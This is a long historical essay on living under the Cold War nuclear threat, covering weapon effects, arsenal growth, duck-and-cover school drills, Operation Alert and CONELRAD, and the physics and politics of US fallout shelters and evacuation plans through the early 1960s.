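# Living under the nuclear threat: civil defence, public fear and the perception of risk in the Cold War

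## The nuclear threat from 1945 to 1991

The nuclear threat of the Cold War was the possibility that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war, by choice or through a crisis that neither side managed to stop. Hundreds of millions of people lived with this threat from the mid-1940s to about 1990, and many governments told their citizens how to prepare. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that more than 125,000 warheads have been built since 1945 and that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia built about 97 percent of them. No state has used one in war since August 1945, when American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

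Governments relied mainly on deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. For the threat to work, enough weapons have to survive a surprise attack to strike back, and the other side has to believe that its opponent would fire them. Both superpowers therefore spread their weapons among bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and kept many of them ready to launch at short notice. Civil defence was meant to protect civilians if deterrence failed, through measures such as warnings, drills, shelters and evacuation. How much it could achieve depended on the weapons' effects, how many would arrive and how much warning people had, all of which changed several times in 45 years.

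### What the weapons do

The bombs of 1945 were atomic bombs, which work by fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds fusion, in which light hydrogen nuclei join to form heavier ones. Fusion needs temperatures of millions of degrees, so a hydrogen bomb contains an atomic bomb as its trigger. Neutrons from the fusion can then split uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. In a typical hydrogen bomb, about half the energy comes from fission and half from fusion (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977, *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*).

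A nuclear weapon's yield is the energy of its explosion, given in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT). The first atomic bombs yielded very roughly 20 kilotons. Pure fission weapons could reach several hundred kilotons, but hydrogen bombs had no such practical limit. The largest American test, in March 1954, reached 15 megatons, and the largest Soviet test, in October 1961, reached about 50.

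A nuclear explosion harms people mainly through heat, blast, immediate radiation and fallout. For an atomic bomb that explodes in the air at moderate height, Glasstone and Dolan's rule of thumb is that about 35 percent of the energy goes into heat, 50 percent into blast, 5 percent into radiation in the first minute and 10 percent into radiation that the debris gives off later.

The heat from a nuclear explosion arrives first, at the speed of light. On a fairly clear day, a one-megaton explosion can cause moderately severe burns to bare skin 12 miles (19 kilometres) away. The heat also starts fires. The blast wave, a front of compressed air followed by winds of up to several hundred kilometres an hour, arrives seconds to minutes later, depending on distance. According to *Effects of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the US military field manual FM 8-9, flying debris and the throwing of bodies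 cause far more injuries than the pressure itself. Someone far enough away to survive can therefore avoid some of the harm by getting down behind something solid after seeing the flash, but doing so makes no difference close to the explosion.

The distance at which a nuclear explosion damages buildings depends on its yield. According to the field manual, an air burst produces enough pressure to damage most ordinary buildings moderately or severely out to 0.7 kilometres for one kiloton, 3.2 for 100 kilotons and 15 for ten megatons. These distances grow with the cube root of the yield, so a weapon with eight times the energy reaches twice as far and covers four times the area. By that rule, a 20-kiloton bomb damages buildings out to about 1.9 kilometres, an area of some 11 square kilometres. A ten-megaton bomb has 500 times the energy and covers about 700 square kilometres, more than 60 times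 the area. An atomic bomb could wreck the centre of a large city but leave suburbs from which help might come, while a large hydrogen bomb could damage the suburbs as well.

Immediate radiation consists mainly of gamma rays and neutrons, which air absorbs within a few kilometres. According to SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a study by an international scientific committee, people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki who were near enough to receive a lethal dose were more likely to be killed outright by blast or heat, although radiation sickness was common among survivors.

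Fallout is radioactive dust that descends after a nuclear explosion, sometimes hundreds of kilometres downwind, and it can kill people whom the explosion itself does not reach. The height of the burst largely determines how much of it lands nearby. If the fireball stays clear of the ground, the radioactive residue rises and disperses over a large part of the globe, and local fallout is slight unless rain brings it down. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporises and sucks up earth, which becomes contaminated and falls back over an area that can be much larger than the area of blast and burns. People cannot see or feel the radiation unless it is very intense. It weakens with time, so shelter can save lives far from the target, even if nothing would help at the centre. The American test of March 1954 made the risk public knowledge when its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew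 of a Japanese fishing boat well outside the danger zone that the United States had declared.

### From American monopoly to rough parity

For four years only the United States had the bomb. At the end of 1946 it held 11 weapons, and *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945–1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) counts 23 bombers that the air force had modified to carry them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, but it still had little ability to strike American cities, since it had only a handful of bombs and no bomber that could reach most of the United States and return. Western Europe was within range much earlier.

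Hydrogen bombs greatly increased the nuclear threat within a few years. The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full two-stage design in November 1955. Norris and Cochran put the combined yield of the American stockpile at 73 megatons in 1953 and 20,491 megatons in 1960, a 280-fold increase. The Soviet air force also acquired its first truly intercontinental bombers and had about 40 by the end of 1956.

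The Soviet launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another) in August 1957 led many Americans to believe that they were falling behind, but the Soviet long-range force stayed small for years. At the end of 1962 it had an estimated 38 warheads on such missiles, plus 138 long-range bombers that could carry 392 weapons. The rest of the Soviet stockpile of about 3,300 warheads was mostly shorter-range weapons, many of which threatened Europe.

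The table gives Norris and Kristensen's estimates, as republished in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. The world total includes Britain, France and China.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 374 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 30,914 |
| 1967 | 31,233 | 8,339 | 39,903 |
| 1978 | 24,826 | 25,393 | 51,024 |
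| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 70,481 |
| 1991 | 17,287 | 35,000 | 53,562 |

The American column is close to the truth. The U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) gives official annual totals that are about 1,850 lower for 1962 and 1,700 higher for 1991, with a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The Soviet column is much less certain because Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, and outside analysts had to rely on American intelligence estimates that often differed.

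In these estimates the Soviet total passed the American one in 1978, but whether the two sides had reached parity depends on which warheads are counted. By the US Defense Department's count, the United States still led in strategic warheads, those that each side could deliver against the other's homeland, by 9,200 to 5,000 at the start of 1979 and by 9,000 to 7,000 two years later. Much of the Soviet growth came from fitting several warheads to a single missile. Norris and Cochran's count of Soviet warheads on intercontinental missiles rises from 1,666 in 1974 to 5,630 in 1980. Well before the two sides' totals were equal, each could destroy the other's society after absorbing a first attack, which mattered more for deterrence than the exact ratio.

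Missiles cut the warning that civilians could expect from hours to minutes. A bomber needed about ten hours to fly from Soviet bases to the American interior, and the United States and Canada built radar stations across the Arctic to give cities a few hours' notice, enough to begin an evacuation. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes. Radar could detect it only partway through its flight, which left perhaps 15 minutes for a public warning, and in that time people could do little more than go to a cellar. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes. People in Britain, which was much closer to Soviet launch sites, became used to the phrase "four-minute warning". In 1983 the United States began to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes or less.

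During the Cold War, about two-thirds of the operational American strategic force stood on alert. The missiles on alert could launch within minutes and the bombers could take off within about a quarter of an hour, so that an attack would not catch them on the ground. More than 80 percent of Soviet intercontinental missiles were also ready to fire within minutes. This readiness protected the ability to retaliate, but it meant that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

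### The main crises

- 1948–49, Berlin: Soviet forces closed the land routes to the western half of the city, and American and British aircraft supplied it for almost a year.
- 1950–53, Korea: American and Chinese troops fought each other directly, and in November 1950 President Harry Truman said publicly that the use of the atomic bomb was under consideration.
- 1958–61, Berlin: the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pressed the Western powers to leave the city, and in October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point in the new wall.
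- October 1962, Cuba: President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites there, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles after days in which many people expected war.
- 1983: a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and in November NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise that some Soviet officials may have taken for cover for a real attack.

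Tension rose after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and fell quickly after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. He and President Ronald Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles, the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

### Arsenals, the chance of war, and fear

Writers usually date the danger from about 1946 to 1990, which follows the superpowers' rivalry more than the weapons themselves. In 1946 the world was at peace, the bomb existed, and the first plan to put it under international control was failing. By 1990 Germany was reuniting and few people expected the superpowers to fight, yet the world still had some 59,000 warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page that is kept up to date, puts the number at about 12,187 at the beginning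 of 2026. The starting date also suits some countries better than others, since a Soviet citizen had reason to worry from 1945, while an American faced little direct risk at home until the 1950s.

The size of the nuclear arsenals, the chance that someone would use them and the fear that people felt did not rise and fall together. Even the year in which the arsenals peaked depends on the measure. The explosive power of the American stockpile was greatest in 1960, the number of American warheads in 1967 and the number of warheads worldwide in 1986. Nuclear tests, the most visible sign of the competition, peaked at 178 in 1962, according to Our World in Data.

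Analysts cannot count the chance of nuclear use as they count warheads. They have to infer it from crises, false alarms and what leaders later revealed, and the inferred risk does not track the warhead totals. Many historians consider the Cuban crisis the closest approach to nuclear war, and it came when the world had less than half as many warheads as in 1986. By the time the total peaked in 1986, American and Soviet leaders were negotiating, though the number of American strategic weapons on alert kept rising, to about 7,250 at the end of 1989, some 2,100 more than in 1981. There is also a dispute about whether larger arsenals make nuclear war more or less likely. If deterrence works as its defenders believe, a larger force that can survive attack makes deliberate war less likely, but keeping that force on constant alert creates more occasions for an accident.

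Public fear of nuclear war in the United States did not follow the size of the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 11,600 warheads in 1970 to 30,000 in 1980, a decade in which nuclear war had largely dropped out of American public argument. Alarm then returned within two or three years, much faster than any arsenal could grow. This mismatch does not by itself make the public irrational. People who worried more in 1983 than in 1975 may have been responding sensibly to signs that war had become more likely, and warhead counts cannot show whether they were right.

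## What school and city drills trained people to do

American schools began to drill pupils for atomic attack around 1950, when the Soviet Union had a few bombs about as powerful as those dropped on Japan and could deliver them only by aircraft. Radar might not have detected the aircraft in time, so pupils learned one routine for an attack with warning and another for an attack without it. The Georgia State Department of Education's *Civil Defense Manual for Georgia Schools*, from the early 1950s, gives the commands for both.

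### School drills

If the alert sounded in time, the teacher said "Rise", and the pupils stood beside their desks. At "Monitors fall out", those with special duties went to their posts. At "Forward march", the rest walked in single file to the shelter area, usually an inside corridor away from windows, where the teacher lined them up against the wall and told them to sit.

If the explosion came first, the teacher shouted "Bomb" or "Duck". Pupils dropped to the floor, crawled under desks or tables, lay face down with their eyes closed and their arms around their heads, and counted to 20. They then waited for orders. In a room without desks they lay close to a wall. Outdoors they dropped where they stood and could crawl to a ditch or gutter only if it was within three steps. After hearing the explosion, they had to count to 20 before they could get up and run. Older pupils had to recognise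 the flash and act without a command, because a bomb might fall while they were walking to school.

Georgia did not require any of this, and the department described its commands as "not mandatory". Its manual came from a committee made up mostly of teachers and school officials. They seem to have borrowed freely, since one passage refers Georgia's teachers to Oregon's curriculum guides. This fits the historian JoAnne Brown's argument in her 1988 article "A Is for Atom, B Is for Bomb" that educators were largely responsible for bringing civil defence into the classroom. Brown explains that schools could claim part of a federal budget increasingly spent on defence if they justified their requests on defence grounds, in a passage reproduced in a University of Northern Iowa library guide.

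Practice varied considerably between districts. *How 'Duck-and-Cover' Drills Channeled America's Cold War Anxiety* (Pruitt, 2019), which draws on Brown's article, describes teachers in Detroit who sang, told stories and played records while children waited in the refuge area, and a teacher in Newton, Massachusetts, who turned the school shelter into a "reading den". In 1950, New York's mayor announced a plan to use school basements as shelters. Nobody seems to have kept a national count of drills, and adults who later compared memories under a blog post by the historian of science Alex Wellerstein disagreed about whether they had drilled at all. One remembered ducking under a desk in Delaware in 1968, another remembered many drills in California, and two others, in Arkansas and elsewhere, remembered none.

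The lessons around the drills were more uniform. Tran (2019), in *We Must Be Ready*, compared federal, North Carolina and Michigan teaching guidelines with the film *Duck and Cover* and found four themes in all of them: the bomb was one more ordinary danger, children must obey adults, children must be able to save themselves, and an attack was unavoidable. Gregory (2019), in *Civil Defense is YOUR Job!*, found that officials also hoped children would teach their parents. Georgia's model assembly had a fourth-grader hold up a poster of air-raid instructions and ask the other pupils to take copies home and read them to their families.

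### *Duck and Cover* and the identification tags

The Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA), which ran American civil defence for most of the 1950s, commissioned *Duck and Cover* in 1951 from Archer Productions, a New York advertising firm. According to Living History Farm's *Duck & Cover*, the title came from a private school in McLean, Virginia, where an administrator told the producers about the school's "duck and cover" drills. The FCDA is usually credited with paying for the film, but how much it spent is less clear. Atomic Theater, a site on nuclear test films, notes that when the FCDA announced a series of nine films in 1951, it planned for private companies to make them with its backing. Some later films had outside sponsors with their own interests. *The Cold War Meets Commerce* (Chisholm, 2015) traces the longer version of *The House in the Middle*, in which tidy, freshly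 painted houses survive an atomic test better than shabby ones, to the paint manufacturers' trade association.

*Duck and Cover* lasts about nine minutes. A cartoon turtle named Bert withdraws into his shell when a monkey dangles a lit firecracker over him, and the film then cuts to real pupils diving under desks. A boy called Tony is cycling to a Cub Scout meeting when he sees a flash and throws himself against the kerb. A family at a picnic shelters under a blanket. The narrator compares the bomb to fires, car accidents and sunburn, dangers children already took precautions against. In "Atomic Kids" (2010), which a Seton Hall University page on the film quotes, the historian Bo Jacobs argues that the film, despite its cheerful tone, presents attack as always imminent and makes survival depend on children's constant readiness.

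The film was first shown to the public in January 1952 in a travelling exhibition called Alert America, and schools began using it in March with the endorsement of the National Education Association. The FCDA also distributed 20 million copies of a matching pamphlet, according to Oregon History Project's *Duck and Cover, Civil Defense Pamphlet*. DocsTeach's *Duck and Cover*, a US National Archives teaching page, puts the film's audience at "millions of schoolchildren", which is plausible but not based on any published count. Canada did keep figures, which show that about 17,000 people had attended 66 public screenings by April 1953, according to *Duck and Cover* from the Diefenbunker, the country's Cold War museum. The FCDA's statistical report for 1957 listed the film as "obsolete", Chisholm found.

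Some districts also gave pupils metal identification tags like soldiers' tags. Gizmodo, citing Brown's article, reports that New York City bought 2.5 million of them in February 1952 and that by April nearly every child from kindergarten to fourth grade had one. San Francisco, Seattle, Las Vegas and Philadelphia issued tags too. New York had also issued them during the Second World War, and 1.6 million pupils had tags by 1942, according to Viewing NYC's *“Dog Tags” for New York City Students During World War II*. A woman who was at school then recalled staff checking the tags during an air-raid alarm so that they could get the children home. History News Network's *‘This Is Not a Drill’* recounts that many pupils in the 1950s heard that the tags would help parents identify their bodies.

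Lake County, Indiana, tattooed pupils with their blood types. Officials hoped to create a "walking blood bank" so that doctors could give transfusions quickly after an attack. 99% Invisible's *Atomic Tattoos* reports that many of the children accepted it calmly.

### Operation Alert and CONELRAD

Adults had their own drill, Operation Alert, which the FCDA started in 1954 and its successor agencies continued annually until 1961. On 14 June 1954, sirens sounded at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and office workers and shoppers went down into basements and subway tunnels. New Yorkers cleared the streets in less than two minutes, according to CBS News' *Almanac* (2015). Accounts differ on the size of the exercise. CBS News counts 20 cities with some public participation, Papers Past's *U.S. Tests Civil Defence In Atomic Attack*, a press report from that day, counts 41, and WUWM's *The Chilling Reality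 Of Cold War Nuclear Survival* (2014) counts 54.

People in the target areas had to take cover for only fifteen minutes, according to PBS's *Operation Alert*, and could then go back to work. In 1955, New York State made refusing to take cover punishable by a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail, and a small group of pacifists soon tested the law.

Officials practised for much longer. In the 1955 exercise, President Dwight Eisenhower, the cabinet and military leaders spent three days at secret sites 30 to 300 miles from Washington, working through the problems they expected in the first month of a nuclear war. The script placed imaginary bombs on 49 of the country's 92 "critical target cities" and six places in outlying territories, according to Papers Past's *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955). Much of the work was clerical. The CIA's instructions for its own relocation site,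 *Operation Alert 1955*, covered how to count the groups in a coded message and required staff to close each day's business at midnight.

Newspapers printed the imaginary toll the next day. In 1954 it was more than 12 million American dead. In 1955 a California paper, in a report reprinted by Past Daily, gave 617,600 killed, 836,100 wounded and 2,065,500 homeless in five West Coast cities alone. No one could actually estimate the toll to the nearest hundred. The totals depended on how many bombs the planners assumed and how much warning they allowed, and federal planning assumptions for 1955 included an hour's notice in which cities could partly disperse their people. Even so, the government was telling citizens that millions would die while it trained them to stand in a basement for fifteen minutes. It began doing this three months after the March 1954 test had shown that fallout could endanger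 people far downwind for much longer than fifteen minutes.

The government introduced CONELRAD (Control of Electromagnetic Radiation), an emergency radio system, in 1951 to tell the public what was happening. Bomber crews could find a city by homing in on its radio stations, as crews attacking Germany had in the Second World War. CONELRAD was designed to keep Soviet crews from doing this while still broadcasting official instructions. During an alert, television, FM and most AM stations stopped broadcasting. The remaining AM stations moved to 640 or 1240 kilohertz and took turns transmitting on each frequency for a few minutes at a time, so that a navigator could not fix on any of them. Manufacturers had to mark the two frequencies on every radio dial with a small triangle in a circle.

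A station passed on the alert by switching its transmitter off for five seconds and on for five, twice, and then sending a 15-second tone. Lightning could set off false alarms, and the switching damaged some transmitters.

The system faced an unplanned test on 5 May 1955, six weeks before that year's Operation Alert. A Canadian radar station reported unidentified aircraft that turned out to be American B-47 bombers on exercise, and air defence commanders in the western United States declared a "yellow" alert, meaning they considered an attack likely. Oakland sounded its sirens. In Sacramento about a thousand people, including legislators, went to the basement of the state Capitol, but the city's civil defence director waited for confirmation and never sounded the citywide siren. San Mateo County's sirens stayed silent because the man in charge of them was at home ill, and in Nevada the person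 who received the message did not know what to do with it. The alert lasted ten minutes at most, so many stations went off the air but did not have time to start the emergency broadcasts.

Operation Alert could not have revealed these failures so clearly, because everyone knew in advance when it would begin. The government replaced CONELRAD with the Emergency Broadcast System in August 1963. By then the switching no longer served a purpose, because missiles did not need radio stations to find their targets. People did not always believe the new system either. In February 1971 an operator sent out a genuine-looking attack message by mistake. Some stations announced an emergency and went off the air, but others checked and carried on with their programmes.

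### Whether ducking could help

Ducking under a desk could help only people far enough from the explosion to have a few seconds to take cover between the flash and the blast wave. Anyone who saw the flash and went to the window to look would be standing behind the glass when the blast broke it.

The distance at which this applies grows with the cube root of the yield, as does the distance at which buildings are damaged. One megaton is 50 times 20 kilotons, and the cube root of 50 is about 3.7, so the larger bomb produces any given pressure about 3.7 times as far away and over nearly 14 times the area. The blast also takes about 3.7 times as long to reach that distance.

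For an air burst of each size, the table gives the distances, converted to kilometres from Glasstone and Dolan's figures, at which the pressure reaches 6 pounds per square inch (psi) and 1 psi. Ordinary houses collapse at 6 psi, and most windows break at 1 psi.

| | 20 kilotons | 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of 6 psi | 1.4 km | 5.2 km |
| Delay after the flash | 3 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Radius of 1 psi | 4 km | 15 km |
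| Delay after the flash | 10 seconds | 37 seconds |

Ducking could help most between the two radii, especially near the outer edge, where buildings stay standing but flying glass and burns can maim or kill. If a 20-kiloton bomb exploded over the centre of a circular city with a radius of ten kilometres and an evenly spread population, about 2 percent of the people would be inside the inner circle and 14 percent in the ring around it. With a one-megaton bomb, just over a quarter would be inside the inner circle and everyone else would be in the ring.

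A meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 roughly demonstrated the mechanism. Many people went to their windows to look at the flash, and broken glass caused most of the thousand or so injuries. A teacher, Yulia Karbysheva, did not know what the flash was but ordered 44 children under their desks. None of them were cut, but Karbysheva remained standing and the glass severed a tendon in her arm.

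Heat is harder to avoid because it arrives with the flash. By Glasstone and Dolan's formula, a 20-kiloton bomb gives off most of its heat in about a second and a half, which leaves hardly any time to get behind something. A one-megaton bomb takes almost nine seconds, so someone who took cover at once could avoid much of the heat. But its heat also reaches much farther, and on a clear day it could burn people in the open anywhere in the imaginary city.

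Wellerstein's *Duck and Cover All Over Again* (2012) defends the advice to duck and cover. Wellerstein argues that in 1951 the Soviet Union had no intercontinental missiles and no bomb of more than about twice the Nagasaki yield, so ducking could have helped people within a mile or so of the explosion. He accepts that civil defence became harder to justify once both sides had megaton weapons and missiles. The Oregon History Project goes further and calls the advice "worthless" from the arrival of the hydrogen bomb in 1952. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's exhibit label *Bert the Turtle Says Duck and Cover Comic Book* describes the campaign as meant more to prevent panic than injury.

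Ducking has some value even against larger weapons, because the ring around the explosion in which it helps grows with the weapon. Missiles shortened the warning time, which made it much harder to march a class to a shelter, but ducking needs no warning beyond the flash.

Critics have a stronger case about the aftermath. Pupils who got up unhurt after a megaton explosion would have found the centre of their city gone and fires burning around them. Soviet planners might have aimed more than one weapon at the same place. If the bomb had exploded at ground level, pupils would also have needed to stay indoors for days to avoid fallout, which a fifteen-minute exercise did not teach.

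The drills were also slow to adapt to bigger bombs. In Georgia, children stayed down for a count of 20, which was long enough for the blast from a 20-kiloton bomb to pass anywhere it was likely to break windows. After a one-megaton explosion, a child more than about nine kilometres away who got up at 20 would have been standing when the blast arrived, unless the teacher kept the class down. Secrecy explains part of the delay. Wellerstein found that the FCDA struggled to get good information from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, and kept using 20 kilotons as its standard bomb well into the era of megaton weapons.

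### Whether the drills frightened children

Georgia's officials expected teachers to worry that talk of atomic bombs would frighten children. They answered that fire drills reassure pupils that they know what to do, without making them think constantly about fire. They also argued that pupils would be calm if their teacher was.

Former pupils who talk about the drills today often describe being terrified, Wellerstein told Pruitt, and say the drills convinced them the danger was real. Jacobs concludes that American children of the period were deeply troubled by nuclear weapons and feared dying and losing their families. But memories collected decades later are weak evidence about the drills themselves. A frightening drill makes a better story than a dull one, and people may have reinterpreted their childhoods after public opinion turned against civil defence. Will Thomas, replying to Wellerstein's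 post, searched Google's record of printed phrases and found that use of "duck and cover" rose only slightly in the 1950s and was far higher from the 1980s on. By then documentaries such as *The Atomic Café* had made the old films look ridiculous.

Wellerstein remembers similar drills in Stockton, California, after a gunman killed five children at an elementary school there in 1989. Schools began to practise dropping to the ground when a supervisor blew three long notes on a whistle. He does not recall being afraid and thinks children find most drills boring or treat them as a break from lessons. The historian Spencer Weart objected that atomic drills were different. Children expected to survive a fire and go home, he argued, but they did not expect to survive an atomic bomb, and they thought that if they did, they might have no home or parents left.

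Researchers have since studied lockdown drills, in which pupils practise hiding from an armed intruder, using methods that nobody applied to atomic drills at the time. In *Effects of an Intruder Crisis Drill on Children's Knowledge, Anxiety, and Perceptions of School Safety*, Zhe and Nickerson (2007) randomly assigned 74 pupils in the fourth to sixth grades to a group that learned and practised a drill or to a comparison group. Afterwards, the pupils who drilled knew the procedure better than the comparison group, were no more anxious and felt no less safe. The experiment was small, though, and measured anxiety only in the short term.

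A larger study, *Impacts of School Shooter Drills on the Psychological Well-Being of American K-12 School Communities* (ElSherief and colleagues, 2021), compared social media posts from the communities around 114 schools in the 90 days before and after a drill. Signs of stress and anxiety in the posts rose by 42 percent after drills, and signs of depression rose by 39 percent. However, parents and teachers wrote many of these posts, and the researchers could not assign schools to drills at random. The drills also differed widely, and some schools staged realistic attacks.

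A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed this research in *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) and found the evidence limited. It was most concerned about how schools run their drills, and advised schools to announce them in advance and avoid deception and realistic simulations of an attack.

Most atomic drills were closer to the calm kind. Georgia's pupils practised at regular intervals, as they did for fire, and no one acted as an attacker. Judging by the modern evidence, such drills probably made most children little more anxious, though a sudden shout of "Bomb" or a teacher's explanation that the tags were for identifying bodies could well have frightened some. Weart's objection still limits the comparison. Zhe and Nickerson could compare drilled pupils with undrilled ones who faced the same small risk of an intruder. No one made such a comparison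 in the 1950s, and children who never practised ducking also knew about the bomb, so we cannot tell from a memory of fear how much of it came from the drill.

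## Fallout shelters and evacuation plans

Ducking could not protect anyone from fallout. From the mid-1950s, American officials argued about whether to protect people from it by providing shelters near their homes or by evacuating cities before an attack.

### How a fallout shelter works

A fallout shelter keeps people away from radioactive dust while its radiation fades. The dust settles on roofs and the ground and gives off gamma rays, which can pass through walls but weaken in heavy material. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took over American civil defence in 1979. FEMA's public booklet *Protection in the Nuclear Age* (1985) explains that 4 inches (10 centimetres) of concrete give the same shielding as 7 inches of earth, 10 inches of water or 14 inches of books. Shielding depends mainly on the weight of the material, so a family could improvise a shelter from a sturdy table,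 doors and soil-filled chests of drawers.

Radiation from fallout weakens quickly at first and then more slowly. Under the "seven-ten rule", the radiation rate falls to a tenth each time the number of hours since the explosion increases sevenfold. The roentgen is a unit of exposure to gamma rays, and a few hundred roentgens within a week can kill. In FEMA's example, the rate is 1,000 roentgens an hour one hour after the explosion, 100 after seven hours, 10 after about two days and 1 after about two weeks.

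The rule also gives the total exposure. Each period lasts seven times as long as the one before, at a tenth of the rate, so it adds seven-tenths as much. Someone in the open in FEMA's example would receive about 1,640 roentgens between the first hour and the seventh, another 1,150 by the end of the second day and 800 more in the rest of the two weeks, about 3,600 in all. *Human Radiation Injury* gives estimates of how much different buildings reduce exposure, and the table applies them to this total. The last column uses FEMA's descriptions of radiation sickness, which are for exposures lasting no more than about a week and so slightly overstate the harm here.

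| Place | Share of outdoor exposure | Roentgens in two weeks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | All | 3,600 | Death within days |
| Wooden-framed house | 1/2 | 1,800 | Death, even with treatment |
| Basement | 1/10 | 360 | Illness, but more than half survive |
| Under three feet (90 cm) of earth | 1/5,000 | 0.7 | No symptoms |

FEMA expected people to stay in shelters for a few days to two weeks, or somewhat longer in a few places. Leaving early, even briefly, could be dangerous. In the example, a person who left the basement seven hours after the explosion and spent an hour outside would receive about 90 roentgens, a quarter of the dose they would receive in the basement over two weeks. Families could not easily judge the risk themselves because cheap radiation meters were not generally on sale in 1985. FEMA told people to wait for instructions on the radio.

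A fallout shelter gives little protection against blast or fire. FEMA said that the existing public shelters would not protect anyone from blast. Some stronger shelters could, but none would survive a direct hit. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) available online at Atomic Archive, explains why a shelter that withstands blast may not protect people from fallout. An underground station can withstand a good deal of pressure, but without water and ventilation people cannot stay in it until the fallout weakens. In a crowded, sealed room, heat, humidity and carbon dioxide build up and can eventually kill. A large fire overhead can fill a shelter with carbon monoxide or draw the oxygen out of it. In the Second World War, rubble sometimes stayed too hot to approach for days after a firestorm.

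Fallout shelters could help most in small towns and the countryside, where fallout was a greater threat than blast. People in cities were at greatest risk, but a fallout shelter would help them only if the bombs fell elsewhere.

### City evacuation in the 1950s

According to *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1986), a history of the programme by a FEMA planner, the FCDA first sought shelters in the cities. In March 1951 it requested $403 million, including $250 million for shelters, but Congress gave it only $31.75 million in all. Fear that the Korean War would spread had eased, and FCDA officials could not explain how many lives the shelters would save. The agency's director, Millard Caldwell, had also estimated offhand that complete protection would cost $300 billion, and for years opponents quoted this figure as the cost of a merely adequate system.

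Hydrogen bombs changed the plan because Val Peterson, who ran the FCDA under Eisenhower, concluded that they would destroy the cities anyway and that people had to leave first. Evacuation seemed possible while an attack would come by bomber. In a 1955 exercise, Portland, Oregon, emptied its city centre in 19 minutes, with passing motorists picking up pedestrians. However, the exercise covered only the centre, was prepared in advance and took place without a real attack.

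By then, the American test of March 1954 had shown that evacuees might drive into lethal fallout. The administration kept its evacuation policy for another two years and looked for ways to shelter people on the road. Under one plan, people would dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. This would have kept the fallout off them but blocked hardly any of the gamma rays from the fallout on top. Once the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles, evacuation after a radar alarm became impossible.

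The FCDA changed its mind and proposed a national shelter system costing $32 billion. Eisenhower asked a panel of outside experts, later known as the Gaither Committee, to examine the idea. In November 1957 it recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters, which it expected to save nearly half of those who would otherwise be casualties. Eisenhower, who wanted a balanced budget and better relations with Moscow, refused. The government instead advised states, towns and householders to provide their own shelters.

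### Kennedy's appeal and the public shelters

Kennedy was already interested in civil defence as a young congressman. In 1949 he warned Truman that the country was leaving itself open to "an atomic Pearl Harbor", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014). As president, he told Congress in May 1961 that civil defence could not deter an attack or guarantee protection from blast, but he justified it as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, which might happen even if rational opponents were deterred.

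On 25 July, in a televised speech about the Berlin crisis, Kennedy asked for money to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings. He also promised to tell citizens what they could do to protect their families. Congress approved the full $207.6 million he requested, about twice Eisenhower's typical request. Congress had not granted a civil defence request in full since the Second World War.

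Many people took the speech as advice to build a shelter at home, and an argument began over who would be allowed in. In September, L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest, wrote in the magazine *America* that a family could morally use force against neighbours who tried to break into its shelter. Other clergy strongly disagreed. In the same week, the television series *The Twilight Zone* showed neighbours battering down a family's shelter door during what turned out to be a false alarm.

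The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained to Kennedy that a draft of the government's new booklet on fallout was written for people with suburban houses and offered little to tenants in the cities. The administration printed about 35 million copies of a revised version, *Fallout Protection*, which put more emphasis on community shelters. It dropped the idea of posting a copy to every household, and people could instead collect the booklet from places such as post offices.

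Kennedy disliked the public argument and, according to Blanchard, decided to keep civil defence out of the news while federal engineers built up the public system. They inspected basements, tunnels and the windowless middle floors of tall buildings. By November 1963 they had found 110 million shelter spaces, more than twice as many as they had expected, in a country of about 189 million people. Building owners had agreed to let the public use 70 million of these, but the government had stocked only 14 million with food and water, enough for about 7 percent of the population.

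The survey mostly identified shelter that already existed. Where there was too little, building more required money that Congress would not provide. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee on the civil defence budget, believed that shelters did not work and that corner drugstores already held enough medical supplies. After long hearings following the Cuban crisis, the House voted in September 1963 to subsidise shelters in schools, hospitals and similar buildings. Thomas's subcommittee refused the money a few weeks later, and in March 1964 the bill stalled in the Senate because President Lyndon Johnson would not clearly support it.

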